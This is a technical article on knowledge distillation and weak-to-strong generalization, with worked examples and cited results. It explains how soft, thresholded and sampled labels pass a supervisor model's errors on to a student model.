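# Soft and hard weak labels: how much of a supervisor's errors a student learns

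## What soft and hard labels tell a student

In knowledge distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a supervisor model, which most distillation papers call the "teacher". The student needs only a set of inputs and the supervisor's output on each, which serves as the training label. It does not need the supervisor's weights or original training data. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) popularised the method as a way to compress a large model, or an average of many models, into a small one that takes less compute to run. Later researchers trained strong students on the labels of weak supervisors to test whether a student can outperform its supervisor.

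The supervisor's labels contain mistakes whether they are soft or hard, and whoever runs the training has to choose which kind the student receives. Soft labels give the supervisor's full probabilities, so they describe its behaviour, including its mistakes, more exactly than hard labels, which give only its answers. They also show which answers the supervisor was less confident in, which may make those answers easier for the student to overturn.

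### One photograph, three labels

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supervisor that classifies a photograph and assigns 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. The soft label is all four probabilities. The thresholded label is "cat", without the confidence. A sampled label is drawn at random according to the four probabilities, so over many draws about 72% of the labels are "cat", 20% "fox", 6% "dog" and 2% "rabbit".

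Papers use "hard label" for both thresholded and sampled labels, although a student can estimate the supervisor's probabilities from repeated samples but not from a thresholded label. Text from a language model normally consists of sampled labels, one per token (a word or piece of a word), and many users can't get any other kind. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, noted that the interfaces to GPT-4 and Claude 2 returned only generated text, whereas an early GPT-3 interface had also supplied the probability of each generated token.

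The information a soft label adds depends on how many answers are possible. With many classes, it ranks the wrong ones. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will make that mistake far more often than it mistakes a BMW for a carrot. Similarly, one handwritten 2 may get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 gets the reverse, so the labels record which 2s look like 3s. On a yes-or-no question, a probability of 0.45 for "yes" fixes "no" at 0.55, so the soft label adds only a confidence. Much of the work on weak supervisors uses two-answer questions, so arguments about the ranking of wrong classes don't apply to it.

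Temperature controls how soft a label is. A classifier computes a score for each answer, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Temperature T divides every logit before this conversion, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 2 the photograph's label softens to roughly 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08; at T = 0.5 it sharpens to 0.92 for cat and 0.07 for fox. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a higher temperature always makes a classifier's output more uncertain and never changes its top answer. As T falls towards zero, the soft label turns into the thresholded one, provided there is a single top answer. A supervisor's mistake therefore stays a mistake at any temperature, but its strength changes. With two possible answers, for example,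 a wrong 0.02 at T = 1 becomes 0.27 at T = 4.

### How hard a label pulls

Students usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the student gives little probability to what the label favours. For a yes-or-no question, with p the label's probability of "yes" and q the student's, it reads

loss = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Training moves the student's logit against the slope of this loss. The slope of the loss with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), and the slope of q with respect to the logit is q(1 − q). Their product is the slope of the loss with respect to the logit, which is q − p, the student's probability minus the label. With more than two classes, the slope for each class's logit is the same difference. Hinton and colleagues show that applying a temperature T to both models changes the slope to (q − p)/T.

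Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes", scored as 1, and a student already gives 0.8. If the supervisor is wrong, a more confident label pulls the student's answer down more strongly.

| Wrong label | Pull when the student is at 0.8 | Pull when the student is at 0.5 | Where the pull stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Soft, 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Thresholded, 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | never quite, as q approaches 0 |

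For a student at 0.8, thresholding more than doubles the pull of the low-confidence mistake and barely changes that of the high-confidence one. At 0.5, where the student's answer would flip, thresholding increases the pull of the low-confidence mistake tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.50. A correct label of 1 would pull the student at 0.8 upwards with a force of 0.20. If the student also trains on correct labels for questions it treats the same way, two of them outweigh the low-confidence mistake when its label is soft, but it takes four to balance it after thresholding.

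A label sampled from a probability of 0.45 is 0 in 55% of cases, with a downward pull of 0.80, and 1 in the other 45%, with an upward pull of 0.20. The average pull is 0.35 downward, the same as the soft label's, although no single draw produces it.

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, compared sampling tokens with keeping only the most probable ones in language models, where storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes too much space. They trained students of 300 million parameters on a supervisor of 3 billion. When they kept about a dozen tokens drawn at random, the training gradient pointed within 4 degrees of the one from full soft labels; when they kept the twelve most probable tokens instead, it was off by 58 degrees. Keeping only the top tokens also made students overconfident, and more so the fewer they kept, with a thresholded label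 as the extreme case because it keeps only one answer.

### Two meanings of "transfer"

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) writes the supervisor's output as the truth plus an error, g = f + e. The error e has a value on every input, including those where the supervisor's answer is right. When the true answer is "yes", an output of 0.7 has an error of −0.3 and an output of 0.45 has an error of −0.55. Thresholding changes the first error to 0 and the second to −1, so the student gets cleaner labels where the supervisor was right and worse ones where it was wrong.

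To say that an error "transfers" can mean that the student matches the supervisor's probabilities, or that it repeats the supervisor's wrong answers. Either can happen without the other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with outputs [0.49, 0.51] and [0.51, 0.49]. Their probabilities are nearly identical, but they choose different answers. Outputs of [0.99, 0.01] and [0.51, 0.49] lead to the same answer, although the probabilities differ widely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between distributions, is about 0.0008 for the first pair and 0.62 for the second.

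*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports both the average divergence between supervisor and student and their agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two choose the same answer. Accuracy alone inflates agreement. Goel and colleagues note that two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. On a yes-or-no task the figure is 82%, because they will sometimes be wrong together. One remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the largest value that difference could take. Two such models that agreed on 91% of yes-or-no questions would score (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A more direct measure of inherited mistakes is agreement on only the inputs where the supervisor is wrong. When there are only two possible answers, every disagreement on those inputs is an override,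 meaning that the student gives the right answer despite the wrong label.

### With unlimited data, the same wrong answers

If the student has unlimited labelled examples of every input, can represent any function, and trains until the loss can fall no further, it can reach the output that minimizes the average loss on each input. For a soft label, that output is q = p. Sampled labels average to p, so their average loss is the same expression and has the same minimum. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the general version as a standard result, that expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the model reproduces the distribution that generated the labels. For a thresholded label, the student's output goes to 1 if p was above one half and to 0 if it was below.

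All three students therefore give the same answer as the supervisor everywhere, except possibly where its probability is exactly one half. If the supervisor puts 0.45 on "yes" when "yes" is correct, the students put 0.45, 0.45 and 0 on it, and a cutoff of one half makes all three answer "no". Soft labels transfer the supervisor's probabilities and thresholded labels don't, but the students repeat the supervisor's errors either way. Someone with a reason to lower the cutoff to 0.4 would get the correct answer from the first two students, but not from the third.

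The label's confidence mattered a lot in the table, but here it can matter only if one of the assumptions fails.

**Limited data.** *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) compares training on the true class probabilities with training on labels drawn from them, and confirms that the two share a minimum. At that minimum, every example's gradient is zero if the labels are probabilities, but drawn labels still produce gradients that move the student back and forth. The same holds when the probabilities come from a mistaken supervisor. Zhao and Zhu show that, for a finite set of inputs and answers, the student's worst-case distance from the supervisor shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n soft labels and 1/√n with n sampled ones. Halving that distance takes twice as many soft labels but four times as many sampled ones. A student therefore needs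 fewer soft labels to copy the supervisor closely, mistakes included. If the student gets only one sampled label for the input at 0.45, that label has a 45% chance of being right, even though the supervisor's own answer was wrong.

**Limited students.** Suppose a student cannot tell five inputs apart and must give them all the same probability of "yes", which is the true answer on all five. Cross-entropy is lowest when that probability equals the average label. If the supervisor is right on two inputs at 0.9 and wrong on three at 0.45, the soft labels average 0.63 and the student answers "yes" on all five, while the thresholded labels average 0.4 and it answers "no" on all five. If the three mistakes are confident, at 0.02, the soft average falls to 0.37 and the student answers "no" with either kind of label. Soft labels can also do worse than thresholded ones. With three hesitant right answers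 at 0.55 and two confident mistakes at 0.02, the soft average is 0.34 and the thresholded average is 0.6. Real students are less limited, but they do share parameters across inputs, and Li and Cai show that for linear students much depends on which errors the student can represent. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the resulting student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

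**Incomplete training.** If the student at 0.8 trains on one wrong label, with its logit free to move in small steps, a soft label of 0.02 takes only about 3% longer than a thresholded 0 to bring it across the 0.5 line. A soft label of 0.45 takes about four times as long as the thresholded 0, because the gradient shrinks as the student's prediction approaches the label. If training stops between those times, a student trained on 0 or 0.02 has copied the mistake, while one trained on 0.45 still overrides it. Stopping short is also normal in practice, and Stanton and colleagues found that students may fail to match a supervisor even on the training inputs, despite having ample capacity to do so.

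### Whether the supervisor doubts its mistakes

In each of these examples, the outcome depended on whether the wrong labels were near 0.45 or near 0.02. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right, determines how common each kind is. Under the definition Guo and colleagues use, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Their summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size.

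A calibrated supervisor that answers 100 yes-or-no questions with confidence 0.55 and another 100 with confidence 0.98 will make about 45 mistakes in the first batch and 2 in the second, so nearly all of its errors will have soft labels close to 0.5. An overconfident supervisor that gave the same answers would make the same 47 errors with high confidence, and its soft labels would give a student little more information than hard labels.

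A language model's calibration depends on its stage of training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models fresh from pretraining should be roughly calibrated, because if scaling a model's probabilities up or down would lower its cross-entropy, training has not yet reached a minimum. Mattei and Loureiro report that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning make calibration worse. A student can inherit this miscalibration. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the closer a student's probabilities are to its supervisor's, the closer its calibration error must be too.

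### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed the experiment that most of the work on strong students follows. They wanted a stand-in for a future problem, people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in the role of the people. First they fine-tune the small model on correct labels and let it label a fresh set of examples. Next they fine-tune a much larger model on those weak labels. Finally they fine-tune the same larger model on correct labels, to learn what it could have achieved. (The label form varied by task in their own experiments, with soft labels for the language benchmarks and thresholded ones for chess.)

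The performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated from these three accuracies. It is the student's gain over its supervisor, divided by the gain that correct labels would have brought. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. PGR is 1 if the student matches the model trained on correct labels, 0 if it only matches its supervisor, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also make the unlimited-data argument, concluding that a student simply fitted to the weak labels with infinite data should imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero.

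PGR does not measure how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student inherited. Of 100 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor above gets 40 wrong. One student may correct 12 of these and otherwise give the supervisor's answers, while another may correct 20 but get 8 wrong that the supervisor had right. Both reach 72% accuracy and a PGR of 0.6, but the first repeats 28 of the supervisor's mistakes and agrees with it on 88% of questions, while the second repeats 20 and agrees on 72%. A student can only improve on its supervisor by disagreeing with it on some questions. Yao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the student's improvement that rises with the square root of its divergence from the supervisor. Training on soft labels is meant to reduce this divergence.

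## Calculating which part of an error reaches the student

A short calculation shows exactly how much a student gains by departing from its supervisor's labels, if the student trains with squared loss and can produce only outputs that belong to a linear class. Squared loss is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the labels. A class is linear if adding two members, or multiplying one by a number, gives another member. One such student is a network with every layer frozen except the last, whose output is always a weighted sum of the same fixed features. Another is a student that cannot tell some inputs apart.

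Training finds the member of the class closest to the labels. This is the orthogonal projection of the labels onto the class, like the point on a floor directly below a lamp.

### The misfit identity

Let f be the truth, g the supervisor's output and s the student's output, and let ‖·‖² stand for the mean square over all inputs. The supervisor's error is ‖g − f‖² and the student's is ‖s − f‖². The misfit, ‖g − s‖², is the distance that remains between the student and its labels after training. Since g − f is the sum of g − s and s − f, squaring gives

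‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the mean product of two functions over the inputs. If the class contains the truth, it also contains s − f, and the last term is zero. Otherwise, adding a small multiple of s − f to the student's output, or subtracting one, would bring it closer to the labels, and s is already as close as the class allows. What remains is

student's error = supervisor's error − misfit.

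The student learns whatever part of the supervisor's output it can represent. Since the student can represent all of the truth, the part it doesn't learn consists entirely of the supervisor's error.

The identity assumes squared loss, a linear class, a truth inside that class, and enough training data for the student to reach the true minimum. It assumes nothing about the supervisor, so it covers both soft and hard labels.

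### Four inputs, two kinds of label

Suppose the true answers to four questions are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The student must give the same answer to questions 1 and 2, and the same answer to questions 3 and 4. This restriction still allows it to give all four true answers. Under squared loss, the best output for a pair is the mean of its two labels.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean squared error |
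|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Soft labels | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Student trained on soft labels | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0925 |
| Thresholded labels | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Student trained on thresholded labels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The student trained on soft labels sits 0.25 away from each label in the first pair and 0.05 away in the second, so its misfit is 0.0325. Subtracting this from the soft labels' error of 0.125 gives the student's error, 0.0925, as the identity requires. The student learns 74% of the error in the soft labels, compared with 50% for the thresholded labels, but it is closer to the truth because the soft labels have a smaller error to begin with. It also gets input 2 right, where the supervisor is wrong, while the student trained on thresholded labels predicts exactly 0.5 on the first pair.

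The shares differ because this kind of student learns the average error of each group but not the deviations from it. The soft labels for inputs 1 and 2 are too low by 0.1 and 0.6, so the student learns the average error of 0.35 and drops the deviations of 0.25 on either side. After thresholding, the errors are 0 and 1, which raises both the average and the deviations to 0.5.

Doubt spread evenly over a group generally reaches the student in full, while a rare mistake mostly averages out. If ten indistinguishable inputs have the true answer 1 and the supervisor gives 0.7 to each, the labels and the student both have a mean squared error of 0.09. If the supervisor gives 1 to nine of them and 0 to the tenth, the labels have an error of 0.1, but the student learns the average, 0.9, and has an error of only 0.01. Thresholding removes the shared doubt and enlarges the individual mistakes, so a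 smaller share of the error reaches the student.

The share of the labels' error that reaches the student is a poor guide to which labels to use, though. Suppose the student sees the four inputs many times, each time with an answer sampled from the supervisor's probabilities. The average squared error of these labels is 0.30, because each sampled answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The samples average out to the soft labels, so the student again reaches 0.65 and 0.25, with an error of 0.0925. That is only 31% of the labels' error, yet the student is identical to the one trained on soft labels.

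### Calibration within a group

Thresholded labels can also produce the better student, as in the earlier example of five inputs, where the supervisor is hesitant when right and confident when wrong. In another example, a student cannot tell ten inputs apart, the true answer for all of them is 1, and the supervisor gives 0.6 to six and 0.05 to the other four. The soft labels average 0.38, so a student trained on them gets all ten wrong. Thresholding raises the average to 0.6, which is enough for the student to get all ten right.

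For such a group, the student should output the true share of "yes" answers. A student trained on soft labels outputs the supervisor's average probability of "yes", and one trained on thresholded labels outputs the share of inputs on which the supervisor answers "yes". The student whose output is nearer to the true share has the lower squared error.

Soft labels are safe if the supervisor is calibrated within the group, meaning that a fraction p of the inputs it labels p have the true answer "yes". If 50 inputs in the group have a label of 0.3, then 15 of them are truly "yes", and their labels also add up to 15. The same holds for every other value of p, so the mean label in the group equals the true share of "yes" answers. The student outputs this mean, which is above one half exactly when most of the true answers are "yes". It therefore gives the majority answer, which is the best any student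 can do if it has to give the whole group the same answer.

Thresholded labels come with no such guarantee. Suppose a calibrated supervisor gives 0.4 to 60 inputs in a group and 0.95 to another 40. Then 24 of the first and 38 of the second are truly "yes", or 62 out of 100. The soft labels average 0.62, and their student answers "yes" and is right 62 times. The thresholded labels average 0.4, and their student answers "no" and is right 38 times. (The supervisor itself is right on 74, because it can tell the two kinds of input apart. The truth is outside this student's class, so the misfit identity does not protect it.)

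Calibration over all inputs is not enough, because a supervisor can be calibrated overall and still be far from calibrated within a group. For the ten inputs above, the supervisor's labels of 0.6 and 0.05 averaged 0.38, although the true answer was 1 for all of them. If there are also 80 inputs with the true answer 0, which the student can distinguish from the first ten but not from each other, the supervisor could give 0.6 to four of them and 0.05 to the other 76. Six of the ten inputs labeled 0.6 would then be truly 1, as would four of the 80 labeled 0.05. Both rates match the labels, so the supervisor would be perfectly calibrated over all 90 inputs.

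| | Right answers out of 90 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 82 | 0.069 |
| Student trained on soft labels | 80 | 0.048 |
| Student trained on thresholded labels | 90 | 0.020 |

The student's class contains the truth here, so the student's squared error has to be lower than the supervisor's, and it is with both kinds of label. But the student trained on soft labels gives two fewer right answers than its supervisor, which is possible because the identity covers squared error and doesn't guarantee anything about accuracy. This supervisor's expected calibration error would be zero, because that measure groups inputs by the supervisor's confidence. The groups that matter are the inputs that the student treats alike, so a good calibration score is weaker evidence for soft labels than it seems.

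### From linear classes to convex ones

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of the identity for convex classes. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. If it also contains the truth, then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

For instance, if a student's probabilities must stay between 0.1 and 0.9, its class is convex but not linear. If the true probability is 0.8 and the label is 1, this student outputs 0.9. The supervisor's squared error is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.01, so by the inequality, the student's error is at most 0.03. Its actual error is 0.01.

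The proof uses a small step from the student's output towards the truth. Every point along the way is a weighted average of the two, so it belongs to the class. No member of the class is closer to the labels than the student's output, so the step cannot reduce the distance to them, and the cross term ⟨g − s, s − f⟩ must be zero or positive. In a linear class, a small step away from the truth also stays in the class, so the same argument rules out a positive value and the inequality becomes the identity.

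Charikar and colleagues have in mind a strong model that keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns a new last layer from weak labels. They also relax two of the assumptions by allowing the best possible student to have an error of ε and training to use only n examples. The bound then gains terms proportional to √ε and n^(−1/4). Both terms shrink slowly, and halving the second takes 16 times as many examples.

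In the synthetic experiments, a random five-layer network generated the ground truth, the supervisor had two layers and the student had eight. Over 100 tasks, the student's improvement almost exactly equaled its misfit. The same pattern held for predicting properties of molecules with a 12-layer student and a range of two-layer supervisors. It also held in synthetic tests that passed the student's output through a nonlinear function, which makes the class non-convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

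They then used the bound to choose among eight students, each with a different supervisor, by picking the one with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit. This picked the best student on two of three molecular datasets. On the third it picked the fourth best, whose error was 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best. The computed bound was negative for some supervisors. Squared error can't be negative, so the extra terms were clearly not small. The rule also requires some correct labels to measure the supervisor's true error.

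Swapping the roles, so that the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one, reversed the result. The student's error rose by about the amount of the misfit. The supervisor's labels were close to the truth, so most of what the student failed to fit was correct. The same happened with the original roles when both networks had very little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. A large misfit means the student has improved on its supervisor only if the student is able to represent the truth.

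### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

Li and Cai separate these two effects. They split the supervisor's error into a transmitted part, which lies inside the student's class, and a filtered part, which lies outside it. They also let A stand for the error that the student would have with perfect labels, which is zero if its class contains the truth. For a student that projects its labels onto a linear class,

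- supervisor's error = transmitted part + filtered part
- student's error = A + transmitted part

The student therefore beats its supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than A. This explains how the supervisors with an average error of 5 could produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6. In both cases the supervisors' errors have a component of size 4 and another of size 1, and A is 2. If the student filters out the larger component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out the smaller one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisors' average. The same formulas hold for questions with more than two answers, where each label is a list of class probabilities.

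A supervisor's accuracy depends on both parts of its error, but the student inherits only one. On the same four inputs, suppose that one supervisor gives 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. It answers every question correctly, with a squared error of 0.09. Its error is the same within each pair, so all of it reaches the student. Another supervisor gives 1, 0.45, 0.55 and 0. It gets two of the four wrong, with a squared error of 0.15, but its student outputs 0.725 for the first pair and 0.275 for the second, which reduces the squared error to 0.076. Both students answer every question correctly, but the student of the less accurate supervisor has the smaller error.

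This matters most when someone combines several supervisors. The usual approach is to give more weight to those with smaller errors, after allowing for errors they have in common. Li and Cai show that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by how far the student's error exceeds A. The usual approach gives almost no weight to a supervisor whose errors are large but mostly of a kind the student would filter out. Even knowing exactly how large the supervisors' errors are and how strongly they correlate does not determine the student's error. With enough dimensions both inside and outside the student's class, it could still be anything from A to A plus the error of the combined labels.

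Unlabelled data alone cannot show whether the student has improved on its supervisor. In one construction, two possible worlds have the same supervisor labels, the same student outputs and the same misfit of 1, and differ only in the correct labels. The student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Without any correct labels, no method can tell whether the student has improved with better than 50% accuracy in both worlds. A modest number of correct labels helps a lot, however. The number needed to choose good weights depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student's representation.

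Li and Cai simulated 4,000 sets of ten supervisors to see how often accuracy is a misleading guide to a supervisor's value to the student. The student could represent 15 of 60 dimensions. In half of the sets, the errors pointed in random directions, so each supervisor transmitted roughly a quarter of its error, and the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70. In the other half, the transmitted share varied widely between supervisors, and the correlation fell to 0.34. The errors were constructed, and Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors resemble the first half or the second. Burns and colleagues varied how easily a language model could imitate simulated mistakes, but there is no comparable test of label form here. Soft and thresholded labels from one supervisor have different error functions, so again, the labels with the smaller error need not produce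 the better student.

### Where fine-tuned networks depart from the calculation

There is some reason to expect projection to describe real training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite theory in *What Makes a Strong Model?* that very wide networks behave like linear models with fixed features during training, and evidence that language models approximately do the same during fine-tuning. But the calculation assumes a known class, squared loss and training that continues until the loss is minimized, and fine-tuning usually departs from all three assumptions.

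Classifiers normally train with cross-entropy. The result is the same for a student that outputs one probability per group, because cross-entropy also leads it to the mean label. It is different for a student with a logistic last layer, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The average of two such functions is generally not another function of that form, so the class is not convex.

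Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved a similar inequality for cross-entropy, but their theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the labels, whereas standard training minimises the divergence from the labels to the student. The theorem also requires the student to average the outputs of k logistic layers, which adds a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The reversed divergence becomes infinite if a label is exactly 0 or 1 and the student's probability is anything else, so the result applies to soft labels and has no direct counterpart for thresholded ones.

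Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the inequality on four language datasets, with GPT-2 supervising three larger models from the same family and only the students' last layers being trained. The student's loss was below the supervisor's every time, and larger students had both a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the improvement was smaller than the misfit, while under the inequality it should be at least as large. They traced much of the gap to the assumption about the truth, since the students had a substantial loss even after training on correct labels. When they replaced the truth with the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels, the improvement and the misfit matched more closely. Misfit may therefore be a reasonable guide to the direction of change in such models, but its size overstates the gain.

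A second difficulty is that a large network could fit almost any labels, in which case its misfit would be zero and the identity would predict no improvement, as with unlimited data. Any filtering has to come from limits on training, which change what the student can represent in practice. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives an example in which student and supervisor are linear models of identical capacity, both trained to convergence with no penalty on large weights. The student sees only m labelled inputs, which confines its solution to m dimensions. Depending on m, those dimensions may retain more of the supervisor's signal than of its noise, or the reverse. The student loses too much of the signal when m is too small and learns too much of the noise when m is too large.

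The length of training has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues studied linear students that see each example once. These students first learn the directions in which the inputs vary most and learn little in the others, so they copy the supervisor's errors in the directions they have learned and suppress the rest. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained second one. If the true function is simple enough and training stops at a suitable time, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. At other stopping times the improvement is smaller or disappears.

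Many training methods also shrink the student's output towards its starting point, which a projection never does. Li and Cai show that this adds a third term to the student's error, through which an error in the labels can cancel the shrinkage. Suppose the true probability of "yes" for a group is 0.7, and a student starts at 0.5 and moves only halfway to the average label. Perfect soft labels take it to 0.6. If the supervisor overstates the probability as 0.9, the student reaches 0.7. Thresholded labels of 1 take it to 0.75, which is still closer to the true probability than 0.6. The student's shrinkage can also compensate for the supervisor's error. In Moniri and Hassani (2025), *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a linear student with a suitable penalty on large weights corrects for a supervisor whose own penalty was too weak.

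The most fundamental problem is that full fine-tuning changes the student's features. The labels then partly determine which inputs the student treats alike, so there is no fixed class to project onto. Training on a mixture of two supervisors' labels also no longer gives the same mixture of the two students, as Li and Cai note when they restrict their results to linear learners. Moniri and Hassani analyse a nonlinear student that learns a task's easy features from its supervisor and relies on its own pretraining for hard features that the supervisor cannot capture. A projection can account for this pretraining only through the choice of class.

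In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) followed gradient descent in a small nonlinear image network trained on labels from a linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrected the supervisor's labels early in training, but further training could make it worse again. With little data, the student could fit the labels and either generalise well or fail to, depending on how much data there was. Measuring a student's distance from its labels only at the end of training can therefore miss corrections that it made earlier and then lost.

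## Early distillation experiments: more learned per label, but no exact copy

Experiments that came before most of this theory made soft labels popular. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues trained part of a speech recogniser on 3% of its usual data, once with hard labels and once with soft ones. The hard labels came with the dataset, and the soft labels came from a copy of the network trained on the full set. The network classified short stretches of sound into 14,000 states, each a small piece of a spoken sound. It had about 85 million parameters, and the full training set held about 700 million examples from 2,000 hours of English speech.

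| Training data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Dataset's own | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| 3% | Dataset's own | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% | Supervisor's soft labels | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With hard labels, the network did best on its training data and worst on the test, the usual sign of overfitting. Reaching even 44.5% test accuracy required stopping training early, because accuracy dropped sharply afterwards. With soft labels, test accuracy settled at 57.0% without early stopping, which recovered 87% of the accuracy lost by discarding most of the data.

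Hinton and colleagues gave two reasons why a student trained on soft labels can learn from fewer examples and take larger training steps. A soft label that spreads its probability over several answers holds much more information than a single answer, and the gradient varies less from one example to the next.

However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from softness, because the soft labels came from a supervisor that had seen 33 times as much data, while the hard labels came from the dataset. Hard labels made from the supervisor's top answers would have separated the effect of softness from that of the extra data. Those labels would have differed a lot from the dataset's, since the supervisor's top answer was wrong on more than a third of its own training examples.

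A test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave better evidence that the smaller probabilities matter. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its errors came from a single parameter that made its probability of "3" too low. After they adjusted that parameter to suit the test set, the student missed only 14 threes. Thresholded labels could hardly have taught it this, because an accurate supervisor almost never labels another digit "3". The student must have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the supervisor gave to "3" on images of other digits.

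### Is softness enough?

Soft labels might also help simply by discouraging overconfidence. Label smoothing does this without a supervisor, by taking a little probability from the correct answer and spreading it evenly over all the classes. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that it can make a supervisor worse at teaching. On MNIST, a supervisor trained with smoothing was more accurate than one trained with dropout, another method of limiting overfitting (0.59% test error against 0.67%), but its student was less accurate (0.91% against 0.74%). Smoothing trains the supervisor to treat all wrong classes as equally wrong, so its soft labels no longer show which 2s look like 3s.

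In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) repeated the low-data experiment with smoothing as a control. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and varied how much of the data the student got while the supervisor had all of it.

| Student's share of the data | Dataset's labels | Dataset's labels, smoothed | Supervisor's soft labels |
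|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 12.9% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 35.7% | 60.8% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.5% |

Smoothing added about half a point throughout. The supervisor's labels added 25 points when the student had a tenth of the data and 2 points when it had all the data. This confirms the speech result on newer networks and rules out smoothing as the explanation. As in the speech experiment, though, the supervisor had seen more data than the student, and there were no thresholded labels to compare.

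### How many labels a student needs

The worst-case rates that Zhao and Zhu derived in 2023 depend on the number of labels (n), possible inputs (S), and possible answers (A). The distance between student and supervisor here is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The last column applies the rates to 100 inputs with 25 possible answers each, ignoring constants.

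| What the student receives | Distance shrinks like | Labels needed for a distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A sampled answer | √(SA/n) | 250,000 |
| A sampled answer and its probability | SA/n | 25,000 |
| All the probabilities | S/n | 1,000 |

A full soft label gives the student the supervisor's probability for every possible answer the first time an input appears. The student then errs only on inputs it has never seen, so the number of possible answers makes no difference. If each sampled answer comes with its probability, the student learns that probability exactly, but rare answers may take a long time to appear. With sampled answers alone, the student has to estimate every probability by counting, and the error in its estimates falls only with the square root of the number of samples. This disadvantage is smaller when the supervisor is almost certain of its answers, because its samples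 then vary little.

One obvious use of the extra number in the middle option, weighting each sampled answer's loss by its probability, counts that probability twice, because likely answers already turn up more often. With unlimited data, the student's probabilities become proportional to the squares of the supervisor's, which is the same as setting the temperature to 0.5. The photograph with 0.72 on "cat" would end up with 0.92, and a mistaken supervisor's 0.45 for a correct "yes" would become 0.40. Zhao and Zhu show that using the squared difference between the two models' log probabilities as the loss avoids the problem.

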